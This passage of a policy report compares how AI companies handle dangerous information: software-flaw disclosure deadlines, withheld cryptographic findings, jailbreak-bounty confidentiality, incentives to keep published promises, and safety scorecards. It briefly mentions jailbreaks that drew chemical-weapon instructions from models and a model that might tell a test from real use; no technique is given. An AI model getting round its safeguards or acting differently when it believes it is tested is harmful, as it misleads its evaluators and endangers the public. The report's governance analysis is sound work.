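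Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, for a total of 5,087. Maintainers had fixed 629 of these, or about 12%. The share is low partly because some reports were recent and some of the unchecked ones may have been false alarms. Even so, a 30-day deadline could make many flaws public before they are fixed, unless maintainers work faster.

The dashboard also includes something close to the encrypted repository that Wasil and colleagues proposed for research papers. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. This ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries in early November. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries but leaves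 them in the ledger. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day an entry first appeared, so outsiders who want reliable dates would have to save copies of the page. They also cannot use the ledger to learn of flaws that Anthropic never entered.

OpenAI wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it was publishing a policy because coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. The policy is more definite about who handles a security flaw than about when the public hears of it. A security engineer checks each report before it leaves the company, and only a restricted group can read the mailing list OpenAI uses for disclosures. Reports start out private, and OpenAI usually needs the vendor's or maintainer's consent to publish them. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, the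 vendor is unresponsive or careless, the law requires it, or disclosure is essential to protect users, OpenAI or the public interest. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy and says nobody should rely on it, so an outsider would find it hard to identify any publication date that broke the policy.

Google, by contrast, has made its deadlines easier to check. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would, for a trial period, disclose the vendor, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. Anyone can then see whether Google publishes on time. This creates a small attention hazard, because attackers learn that a particular product has a flaw worth looking for.

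Meta, then called Facebook, published a policy in September 2020 on flaws it finds in other organisations' software. The company expected a reply within 21 days and said it would disclose a flaw after 90 days if there was no fix or sign of reasonable progress. Microsoft supports coordinated disclosure but has no known fixed deadline for flaws it finds elsewhere. Google has applied a fixed deadline to flaws in Microsoft's software, and Tech Brew reported in May 2026 that this rigid 90-day rule had caused a dispute between the two companies in 2015. xAI has no known policy on flaws it finds in other people's software.

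Other contracts can keep a flaw secret even when the finder's policy would not. Some organisations that used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws had signed confidentiality agreements. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for these agreements, and Tech Brew reported that the company had since loosened them so that findings could spread more widely among defenders.

The companies ask for much longer silence about flaws in their own safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reward outside researchers who find jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even a jailbreak it has fixed,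 unless it consents. They may therefore have to keep quiet indefinitely, whereas a maintainer who hears from Anthropic about a flaw normally has about a month before the public finds out.

Some of that difference may be reasonable, because an old jailbreak can suggest a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, accept that harmful outputs and full prompts should stay confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to warn governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already allows much of this for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their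 flaw-reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### How the companies disclosed weaknesses in encryption

In 2026, AI models also began finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. These weaknesses are harder to cover in a disclosure policy because thousands of programs may use the same mathematics, and no single maintainer can fix it.

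HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was an easy case. The US standards agency NIST was still evaluating it, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the findings did not affect any system in use, so publication put no users at risk. Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June, four to eight weeks before publishing it on 28 July, and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. It also arranged for a notice to go to NIST's public mailing list at the time of publication. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked the designers for helping to verify the result. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the designers later withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

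In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA, a widely used encryption method, when it uses 1024-bit keys. Experts had long advised against keys that short. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had made it cheaper to forge signatures and break the keys, and that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Anyone still using the short keys could switch to longer ones.

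A month later the companies handled a more serious discovery differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers did not share the weaknesses. Both companies planned to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

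The discovery became known even though the methods were withheld. The US National Security Agency had already referred to it on 2 December, when it urged an immediate move to the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting warnings in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. A British official then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Bostrom's idea hazard applies, since a capable attacker now knows there is something to find. The warning also gave everyone else a reason to start replacing their encryption, which can take years.

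In the three disclosures, the companies published weaknesses in a system that nobody used yet and in keys that people should already have abandoned, and withheld the methods for attacking cryptography in current use. This suggests a sensible rule of thumb, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a rule in advance. Their disclosure policies are about software flaws. Anthropic's allows delay for a compelling security reason, but that exception would cover almost any decision in a case this serious. In their joint statement, the companies said what they were withholding and whom they had consulted, but not how long the restriction would last or who would decide to lift it. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check their statement that they told the government promptly.

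### The six companies compared

In this table, "silent" means that the company has no known public statement on the matter.

| Company | Research papers | Safety reports | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Generally does not publish capabilities research (2023); review procedure not public | Four grounds for redaction, with others possible; promises to disclose each redaction (July 2026) | 90 days; 30 or 45 days for reports from January 2027, with exceptions |
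| OpenAI | Expected to publish less for safety and security reasons (2018); no stated test | May redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety (April 2025) | No fixed deadline (September 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Silent; press reports of a six-month embargo, mainly for competitive reasons | Silent on marking redactions; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks (September 2025) | 90 days, under the rules of Google's Project Zero |
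| Meta | Silent | Silent | 21 days to reply and 90 days to fix (2020) |
| Microsoft | Silent | Publishes results while limiting information hazards and protecting commercial secrets (February 2025) | Coordinated disclosure; silent on deadlines |
| xAI | Silent | May redact for public safety, national security or intellectual property (August 2025) | Silent |

The promises about software flaws are the most precise. Several set a number of days, and the software's maintainer, who is outside the company, knows when the count began. Redaction rules are much looser, apart from Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction. The promises about research papers are the vaguest, and if a company broke one by publishing a capability insight, there would be no outside party like the maintainer to object.

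## Reasons for and against publishing the rules

A company that publishes no rule on dangerous information may have a strict one in private. Publishing the rule would be worthwhile only if doing so made the company more careful or helped others be careful, and if the text did not reveal too much.

### The case for publishing

Conjecture gave three reasons for releasing its policy in 2022. The first was accountability, because a company that has publicly promised to guard capability insights can expect public shame if it leaks them. The second was that organisations with similar policies could work together more confidently. For example, a researcher at one safety group might want to ask a colleague at another about an odd training result. If each group knows the other's rules, she can tell him at the start who else may hear about it, and they don't have to invent an agreement. The third was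 that other people might improve the policy. Its reviewers had disagreed about parts of it, and Conjecture was sure that better versions were possible.

Accountability is a weaker reason for a large company to publish its rules than for a small one. Conjecture acknowledged that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was enough because alignment is a small field. OpenAI and Google have hundreds of millions of customers, and few of them would stop using a product because its maker had accidentally revealed a training technique. The argument that publishing may lead to better policies applies to companies of any size, since anyone can copy a good clause.

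Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader argument on AI Lab Watch, his website tracking what AI companies do about extreme risks. He wrote that when a company identifies a good action, it should generally announce the action as well as take it, and demonstrate it where relevant. An announcement draws attention to the action, makes the company more likely to follow through, lets it take credit, and encourages rivals to take similar action. He also wanted companies to explain their plans for various situations, while making clear which statements were plans and which were binding commitments.

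He also suggested that companies make conditional promises, which are useless unless the other companies know about them. Some measures, probably including withholding capability insights, hurt a company that adopts them alone and achieve little unless the others join in. If a single company keeps a cheaper training method secret while its rivals publish similar ones, it loses scientific credit and hardly slows the spread of the idea. It could instead promise to withhold such methods once it had assurance that every other leading company would do so, and say what assurance it would accept.

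Publication also lets outsiders compare a rule with its later versions. *Silent Revision* (2026) does this for frontier safety policies, checking the edits companies made against their own accounts of what they had changed.

### When a promise binds

A company that cares about the danger may keep its rules whether or not anyone is watching. If a company would rather break its rules, a public promise to keep them makes a difference only if breaking that promise would do the company more harm than good.

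Economists have long analysed crime in this way. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. According to *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), the deterrent is, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore counts as $100.

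Suppose a company gains g by breaking its promise, loses c if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. It has an incentive to keep the promise when p × c is greater than g, which means p must be greater than g/c. If the gain is 5 and the loss is 20, the chance of being caught must exceed 25%. The table varies these illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Gain from a breach | Cost if caught | Detection must exceed |
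|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is known only inside the company | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| The company publishes the rule | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Competition then doubles the gain | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| The law adds a penalty to the published rule | 5 | 50 | 10% |

Publishing a rule increases the penalty for being caught breaking it, because journalists, customers and employees can point to the sentence that the company broke. It usually does little to make detection more likely. If a researcher describes a secret technique to a friend over dinner, nobody else hears the conversation, whether or not the rule against it is published. If breaking a rule brings a gain of 5 and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the gain on average.

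The main exception is a rule whose breach some outsider can already see, such as a deadline for disclosing a software flaw.

A promise can also stop binding without any change in its wording. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens voluntary safety commitments, because rivals that don't spend money on safety can undercut a company that does. In the table, doubling the gain cancels the entire effect of publication.

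A company that repeatedly breaks its word is likely to be caught eventually, but it can still gain more than it loses. Stigler gives the formula: if the chance of detection is p each time, the chance of at least one detection in n breaches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per breach, the chance over ten breaches is 65%. If the company gains 5 from each breach, ten breaches bring in 50, while a single scandal that loses it 20 has an expected loss of only 13. The threat of scandal also can't deter a company whose reputation is already ruined. Stigler makes a similar point about criminal penalties: if a minor assault and a murder carry the same punishment, offenders have no extra reason to avoid murder. Critics who want to deter serious leaks should therefore avoid treating every small lapse as a disgrace.

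Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction affects crime more than the severity of punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. If companies respond in the same way, better checking would do more to make them keep their commitments than extra publicity would. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without revealing all the evidence, and that whistleblowers who expose false claims should be well paid. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government, and concluded that such promises need clear definitions and some means of public verification to influence behaviour. An auditor could check whether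 a company follows a confidential rule, but the public would not know whether the rule was a good one.

### What silence reveals

Economists have argued that good companies will publish without being told to, and that readers should assume the worst about the rest. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain and test this argument in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*.

Suppose that inspectors grade restaurants from 1 to 5, that each grade is equally common, and that customers see a grade only if the restaurant displays it. If no restaurant displays its grade, customers assume the average, which is 3. Restaurants with a 4 or 5 then gain by displaying theirs. The remaining restaurants average 2, so those with a 3 display their grades as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the restaurants with a 2 follow. Only those with a 1 display nothing, so customers are right to assume that a restaurant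 with no grade on display has the lowest one. Economists call this process "unravelling".

If AI companies behaved like these restaurants, those with strict infohazard rules would publish them, and readers could conclude from Meta's silence about research papers that it had the weakest rules or none. But this unravelling happens only if outsiders can verify the disclosures and companies lose little by making them.

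Disclosure costs matter less than one might expect. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), they rule out complete unravelling, in which every company discloses, only when they are so high that some companies would do worse by disclosing than by letting everyone believe the worst. A company might be in that position if its rules revealed a dangerous secret, but hardly if they covered only who reviews research papers and how long the review takes.

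Verification is a bigger problem, because few people can confirm that a company's staff follow the rules on its website. A careless company could quickly copy a careful one's policy. It would look worse if someone caught it breaking a published rule, but that risk is small when detection is unlikely. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a similar temptation in the market for AI systems, where a company may attract more users with signs of trustworthiness than with evidence they could check.

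People also infer too little from silence, even when every disclosure is true. Jin and colleagues had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. They earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

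The players had 45 rounds to learn, but their behaviour reached the predicted result only when they were told the true number after every round and took turns in both roles. People who read AI companies' policies get no such feedback, and may never find out what a silent company was doing.

A public list of silent companies might help readers, but the evidence is mixed. In an early account for VoxEU, the researchers reported that telling receivers how often senders with each number had kept quiet improved the receivers' guesses and led to more disclosure. In the revised version of their paper, such summaries did not appear to change behaviour.

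Real markets are more complicated than the restaurant example. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete because sellers disclose selectively or make bad news hard to find or understand. In the paper's experiment, people chose among AI systems of varying quality, and seeing one of two quality scores helped them avoid the poor ones. Partial disclosure can therefore be useful. However, the researchers chose which score to show, whereas an AI company publishing part of its policy would choose the part itself.

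A company may also stay silent for reasons other than lax rules. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a firm may hold back good news because sharing it would mean having to explain its silence when the news was bad. Other sellers may avoid gathering information in case somebody later demands it. For the same reason, an AI company might avoid writing an infohazard policy at all. Outsiders could ask each company whether it has a written policy and who approved it, since it could answer both questions without revealing any secrets.

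Confirming only that a review procedure exists would still prove little about whether it is adequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside reviewers should publish about an AI company. It warns that readers may feel falsely secure if they treat the company's participation as proof that its practices are adequate. Anthropic's statement that it has an infohazard review procedure could mislead readers in the same way.

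### Whether published rules help attackers

One objection to publishing the rules is that thieves and spies would learn what they have to get around. Computer security experts have long debated this, and most now distrust secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used," which leaves only the key to be kept secret.

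*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies this history to AI. It concedes that hiding a system can make an attack harder, because attackers must first learn how it works. But hiding a system doesn't remove its flaws, so designers who rely on it may feel safer than they are. They also lose the help of outsiders who would have found those flaws. The paper supports coordinated vulnerability disclosure but does not recommend disclosing every detail.

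Conjecture's policy showed that Leahy, the chief executive, had access to every secret project, and it named his successor. Both facts would have been useful to a spy, but the same passage also let friendly readers warn that he might become a bottleneck. The company could have had most of the benefit with less risk by publishing the role and leaving out the names, although a spy would probably have guessed the chief executive anyway.

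Conjecture called the access document for each secret project a minor security hazard and kept it private. The company could therefore publish its procedure without revealing whom to approach about a particular project.

Lists of forbidden topics are harder to publish safely. A general entry such as "unpublished training methods" reveals almost nothing, but a specific one such as "training models on texts in order of difficulty" gives away the idea it is meant to protect. Changes to a list are revealing too. If a company adds a topic, its rivals can guess that it recently discovered something in that area. Kosoy had the same worry about listing the missing ingredients of powerful AI.

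Kerckhoffs's principle also works better for some dangers than for others. Programmers can patch a software flaw once it is exposed, but nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen. The *Pitfalls* paper mentions a suggestion that AI may be closer to biosecurity than to computer security, because its weaknesses are similarly hard to fix. The paper also warns that people tend to game a measure once they know decisions depend on it. If a company announced that any paper scoring below 3 on its risk questionnaire could skip review, its researchers would soon learn which answers keep a score below 3.

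These reasons justify withholding some details, but not the whole policy. A company can publish the broad categories the policy covers, the default for new findings, the role of the person who decides and the consequences of a breach. An attacker would gain little from learning, for example, that a committee has 14 days to review a paper. The company can show the detailed topic list to an outside reviewer instead of publishing it.

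### Lawsuits and vague wording

A company's lawyers may also object to publication because a customer or shareholder might sue if the company promises that "no employee will disclose a capability insight" and an employee does. The lawyers will advise the company to say instead that it "aims to take appropriate care", because a failure to do so is hard to prove. The published rules might then be worse than those the company would have written for its own staff.

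There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has shaped infohazard policies, but the worry is reasonable. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that a drug company may say nothing about its products' possible health risks because it could be sued. Fear of lawsuits would also fit the hedged wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on software flaws, though companies may also hedge because they can't predict the future.

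The risk of a lawsuit partly benefits the public, since it gives companies a reason to keep their promises. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety practices at AI companies makes it hard to verify their claims or to establish who is liable for harm. If a company avoids lawsuits by publishing nothing, anyone it harms has less evidence.

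A company can limit its exposure without becoming vague by promising things within its control. Stigler observes that promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" are hard to enforce, so people either don't make them or enforce them only after a flagrant violation. "We will prevent dangerous leaks" is a promise of this kind. "Two named officers will review every paper on training methods before publication, and we will report the number of reviews each year" is much easier to keep and easier to check. But a company can follow such a procedure perfectly and still approve a dangerous paper.

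### Commercial secrets and embarrassment

Critics of the word "infohazard" fear that companies will use it to present ordinary secrecy as responsible. A published policy could make this worse by giving managers an official, public-spirited reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

The companies' joint promises already allow both public and private reasons for withholding information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out their safety commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company can weigh the public's interest against its own and need not say which exception it used. It is still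 supposed to share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The commercial argument against openness is familiar in the security field. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* notes that technology firms long opposed openness about their products, arguing that it would discourage innovation, but openness increased and does not seem to have crippled the industry. The AI companies' fear of losing an expensive training method is better founded, because knowing how a cipher works does not let a competitor take its maker's customers.

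A good policy would therefore limit abuse by ruling out certain reasons for withholding a finding and recording the real one. A larger company could adopt Conjecture's exclusion of "PR hazards" and require whoever withholds a finding to note whether the reason is public danger, commercial value or both. An outside reviewer could then read a sample of the notes. Without a written policy, an employee who thinks managers are hiding an embarrassing test result has no rule to cite.

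### Whether more withholding is good

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a company that withholds more information is being more careful. Many people who worry about AI disagree, and their dispute affects which practices should count in a company's favor when companies are compared.

Some alignment researchers would publish almost nothing about AI. They reason that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so any useful insight will probably help the larger group more. They also think alignment is more fragile, since a small mistake can make a safety method worthless. On this view, a paper should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and few papers do. The same applies to discussing ideas that are already public, because discussion draws more attention to them.

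Other alignment researchers reply that this overestimates the power of an idea. Researchers come across far more ideas than they can try and ignore most of them, but they lack knowledge of which ones work. If so, a speculative essay does little harm, while a tested trick that makes training cheaper calls for caution. They also argue that secrecy damages safety research, because people who are afraid to discuss a subject stop thinking clearly about it.

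Secrecy can also weaken public decisions. Suppose biosecurity experts ask a government to stockpile respirators for 80 million people at $500 each, a total of $40 billion. Legislators will want to know what threat could justify the expense. If the experts refuse to describe the threat, the legislators must either trust them blindly or reject the request.

#### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for openness about what AI models can do. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, which was deciding how much to publish about its tests. He wanted the group to share its test tasks, its results and its observations about models' strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing for it to release small improvements in the design of AI agents (models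 set up to carry out tasks by themselves) where these were hard to separate from the results. He did not argue for publishing every training method.

Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. Companies decide how much to spend on security based on what a thief could do with their models. Governments react to evidence of dangerous abilities. A developer might also trust a test because it wrongly assumes that its model cannot tell the test from real use. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

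The drawback is that impressive results attract investment and speed up progress. Christiano considered this drawback real but smaller than many people feared. The researchers pushing AI forward already knew roughly what their models could do, so published results mostly informed everyone else. Many discoveries were also hard to prevent. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently found that the model did better when it reasoned step by step.

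He also argued that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when AI was more powerful and safety work more productive. On that guess, the later delay outweighs the earlier speedup if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a day now.

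Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing this kind of information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called the figure a "wild guess" and said his post was not a complete argument. Part of it is now dated, because when he wrote it companies had invested little in agents compared with the underlying models. They have since invested heavily in both, so there may be fewer easy improvements left to use up. His point about informing people outside the industry does not depend on how much companies have invested.

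He also wrote that "there is no default “safe” option" when in doubt, because staying silent can limit public understanding of AI, which could itself lead to catastrophe.

#### Total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, made a bold proposal for openness in *AI 2040*. The group presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China regulate AI development together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

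Plan A depends on what the group calls total research transparency. Nearly everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, would be open to everyone. Members of the public could pay to run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay protected.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supported the idea in an essay for Planned Obsolescence. She had just helped produce METR's report on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, in which companies controlled what METR could publish. She wrote that outside evaluators currently have to justify each request for information in advance, so they can ask about dangers they already suspect but are unlikely to discover new ones. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know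 of any unlocked doors.

Cotra thought transparency would make rules easier to write and enforce. Now, people writing a rule have to anticipate every loophole, because outsiders cannot see what a company is doing. If outsiders could see everything, a vague principle might be enough, since experts at rival companies would quickly notice when someone violated its spirit. In the formula, the chance of detection would be close to 100%, so a company would have reason to keep a promise whenever being exposed would hurt it more than breaking the promise would help it.

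Cotra called the proposal "a very tall order", because governments would have to force powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expected a more limited system of outside audits instead. The plan's designers accept that secret projects could use what the companies revealed. By their very rough estimate, about 67% of new algorithms would leak under total transparency, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside secure data centres. They prefer transparency because they fear badly designed regulation more than secret projects. They also expect companies to put less effort into new algorithms if they had to share them immediately.

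Critics reply that someone could use a published technique to make an existing open model dangerous, and the model's owner could not recall the copies. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions, but welcomes wider knowledge of how companies train AI and urges safety advocates to stop calling for secrecy.

Plan A gives little guidance to a single company today, because it proposes total openness together with a treaty that limits how fast AI advances. Without such a treaty, a company that published all its methods would help its rivals, including the most careless, and nothing would slow them down. Someone could therefore consistently support Plan A and still want Anthropic to keep a cheaper training method secret this year.

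### What "stringent" should mean

Given Christiano's argument, it would be a mistake to call a company stringent just because it withholds a lot. A company that conceals its models' dangerous abilities may leave the public less safe, and a rule that lets it conceal whatever it likes does not restrict it.

Stringency is better understood as how far a commitment narrows the company's choices. Compare two imaginary promises:

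- Company A: "We will not publish research on model capabilities unless our chief executive approves."
- Company B: "We will publish the results of our safety tests within 90 days of releasing a model. We will not publish new training methods until an outside panel has cleared them."

Company A will probably keep more secrets, but its chief executive can publish or withhold anything, so the promise hardly restricts the company as a whole. Company B has given up some of its freedom both to keep secrets and to share them. Its commitment is stricter, even though it may publish more.

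Anyone comparing real commitments should therefore record limits on sharing and limits on secrecy separately for each kind of information. Protecting the weights of the most powerful models has broad support, and even Plan A would keep them secure. For test results, a strict duty to publish may protect people better than a strict duty to withhold. Capability insights are the most disputed, so anyone who gives points for withholding them in a scorecard should say openly that they have taken a side.

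## What existing scorecards of AI companies measure

Several groups already grade AI companies on their safety promises. None has a scale for commitments about dangerous information, but all have had to decide what counts as evidence, how to treat a company that publishes nothing, and whether to reward companies for making strict promises or for keeping the promises they make. Anyone comparing commitments about dangerous information would face the same decisions.

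### Conduct under the White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published in August 2025, examines whether the sixteen companies kept their promises.

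The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, using the promises' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Press reports and leaks did not count. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%.

The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, which had three items: security measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it for their work. The paper's abstract reports an average score of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero, but its tables show an average of 23% and ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, which does not appear to develop frontier models. It gets full marks by default in the tables, while the abstract's figures are consistent with a score of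 zero. The other fifteen companies average about 18%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may still protect its weights. For example, the researchers gave OpenAI a zero for detecting insider threats, although their entry cites a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Anthropic earned that point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the point for limiting access because the policy described access controls without saying that they covered the weights. Adding a sentence to say so might have raised Anthropic's score on this promise from 67% to 100% without any change in its security.

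The researchers accepted that complete openness about security could help thieves. But each of the three items had been met by at least one company, so the researchers thought the other companies could probably disclose more without much risk.

Companies whose main models produce no images or audio also received all four points by default for watermarking such content. In the paper's tables, half of Palantir's 14 points are for precautions the researchers thought it didn't need to take. A scorecard for infohazard commitments would need a separate mark for "does not apply", or a company with no dangerous information to withhold could look exceptionally careful.

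### Rating companies and rating their documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June, including news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. Each expert decided privately how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades therefore reflect both what companies promise and what they do, in no fixed proportion.

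SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, takes a much narrower approach. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on their frontier safety policies alone, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The median company scored 18%. A policy that combined the best passage from any company on each criterion would score only 51%.

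The table shows results for seven large companies. The percentages in the first and last columns measure different things, so readers can compare how the companies rank in those columns but not the percentages themselves.

| Company | White House promises: items met (end of 2024) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI's score for the safety policy (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | 33% |
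| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| Google, or Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | 18% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | 16% |

In the index, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. SaferAI gave its third-highest score, 24%, to G42, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy. The paper's figures predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its online ratings. The paper's score for Anthropic is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

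All three scorecards rank OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead because its policy made more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch, which also covered safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. These results are compatible, because Google DeepMind could easily be the more careful company despite its vaguer policy.

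A company can also write a good policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and risks, although its policy had committed it to sharing test results. They scored policies at face value, so companies got the same credit whether or not they kept their promises. They also checked whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

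METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same twelve policies without scoring or ranking them. It quotes their passages on each subject alongside the relevant parts of California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. A table shows which policies contain each element. For example, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

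This is a fair way to show what the policies have in common, but it gives little indication of how much they require. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies whose policies cover the security of model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures, because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, whose policy spends nearly three pages on security, scored 74%. A reader who saw only METR's table might think that the two companies had made similar commitments.

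### What the scorecards ask about dangerous information

None of these scorecards has an item on what a company's researchers may publish or tell people at other firms. A few items are related, and most of those give companies credit for disclosure.

The item in the White House study closest to an infohazard rule is about joining a forum where companies exchange information about risks. To earn the point, a company had to belong to a forum that restricts "who can join and what they do with the shared information", and the information had to be sensitive enough to need such control. Seven of the sixteen companies qualified, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The researchers therefore gave credit for limiting who hears dangerous information, which is part of what an infohazard rule does. But a company could qualify through membership alone, whatever rules it set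 for its own staff.

Another item gave a point for sharing non-public information about risks with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that let a government institute test their models. Meta had said it met its promise to share information by publishing details of its models. The researchers disagreed because they wanted evidence that it had also shared information that wasn't public.

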